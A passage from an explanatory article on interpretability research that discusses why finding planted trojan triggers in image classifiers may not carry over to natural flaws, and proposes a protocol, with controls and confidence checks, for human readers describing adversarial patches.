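Across the benchmark and the competition, people found each patch and each natural object with the help of at least one method, but the style trojans remained unsolved.

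### Why success with trojans may not carry over

A planted trigger is probably easier to find than a natural flaw. Casper and colleagues note that training a network to respond to a planted trigger tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the answer, and they chose triggers that most people would recognise. Survey participants also knew that one of the eight options was right. With an ordinary patch, the cause could be a weak association, a combination of several features, or a texture that no list would include.

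Some of the planted objects had a weaker effect, with forks and donuts producing the wrong answer in fewer than half the test images. But each object still had a single name that the researchers had chosen in advance. Casper and colleagues point out that a method that fails on the benchmark may still be useful for finding other flaws. Success on the benchmark shows that people can find a cause when it is easy to name.

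The known answer is also incomplete, because the researchers know that they pasted in a smiley emoji but not which of its properties the network learned. It could have learned the face, the yellow disc or some finer detail. The researchers blurred the patch's edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to respond to a sharp boundary, and they varied its colours and added noise. This makes a very fine pattern less likely, but it doesn't show whether the network learned the face or the disc. To find out, someone would have to edit the emoji just as they would edit the bee patch.

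### A protocol for human readers

The studies above suggest a way to avoid most of these problems when collecting descriptions of a patch. The people describing the patch don't need to be experts, but they shouldn't know the target class, the network's answer or the experimenter's theory. Knowing the target can change what people see, as with the crane-like "pufferfish" patch.

People should first describe the patches in their own words, because a list of options suggests answers to them. Ideally, they see several patches that cause the same error, each shown both enlarged and at its size in the final image. They should see a fixed list of, say, eight descriptions, in random order, only after giving their own.

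The result means more when the wrong options are plausible. If the list for the bee patch offers "colourful balls", "a bicycle" and "a snowy field", nearly everyone will choose the balls. The list should include descriptions that fit almost as well, such as "shiny surfaces", "a mixture of bright colours" and "a fine woven texture", as well as "none of these". Dujmović and colleagues found their alternatives by asking 20 other people to name what they saw in each image, which keeps the experimenter from choosing options that are too easy to rule out.

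Control images are just as important, and some should be patches from the same image generator that do not fool the network. Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose "colourful balls" for the patches that work, and 45 of another 100 choose it for the patches that don't. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Most of the apparent agreement would then arise because the generator often draws balls, and it would be little evidence of what causes the error. Comparing the 60% with a chance level of 12.5% would have made the description look far better supported.

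Other controls should be pictures of planted triggers, for which the experimenter knows the answer. If readers can't identify a planted strawberry, their failure to find anything in the bee patch means very little. The experimenter can identify readers who are clicking at random by including a few questions with obvious answers, like those in Casper's and Veerabadran's studies.

Readers should also rate their confidence in each answer, and Borowski's three levels are enough for this. The experimenter can use the planted triggers to check whether confidence predicts accuracy. Confidence is a useful guide if, for example, confident readers are right about the triggers 80% of the time and unsure readers 25% of the time, but the experimenter should ignore it if both groups are right equally often. Readers who say they are guessing but still do better than the controls may be responding to something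 they can't name, and the experimenter can repeat the test with more people or with enlarged and sharpened patches.

Agreement among readers shows that a feature is visible, but not that it affects the network, so the readers should finish by making predictions. The experimenter shows them pairs of edited bee photographs they haven't seen before. One photograph in each pair has the balls redrawn without the fine texture, and the other has the texture without the balls. The readers predict which one the network will classify as a fly, and the experimenter then runs the network on both. If 90% of readers choose the photographs with the balls, but the network mostly classifies the ones with the texture as flies, those readers have named the wrong cause.
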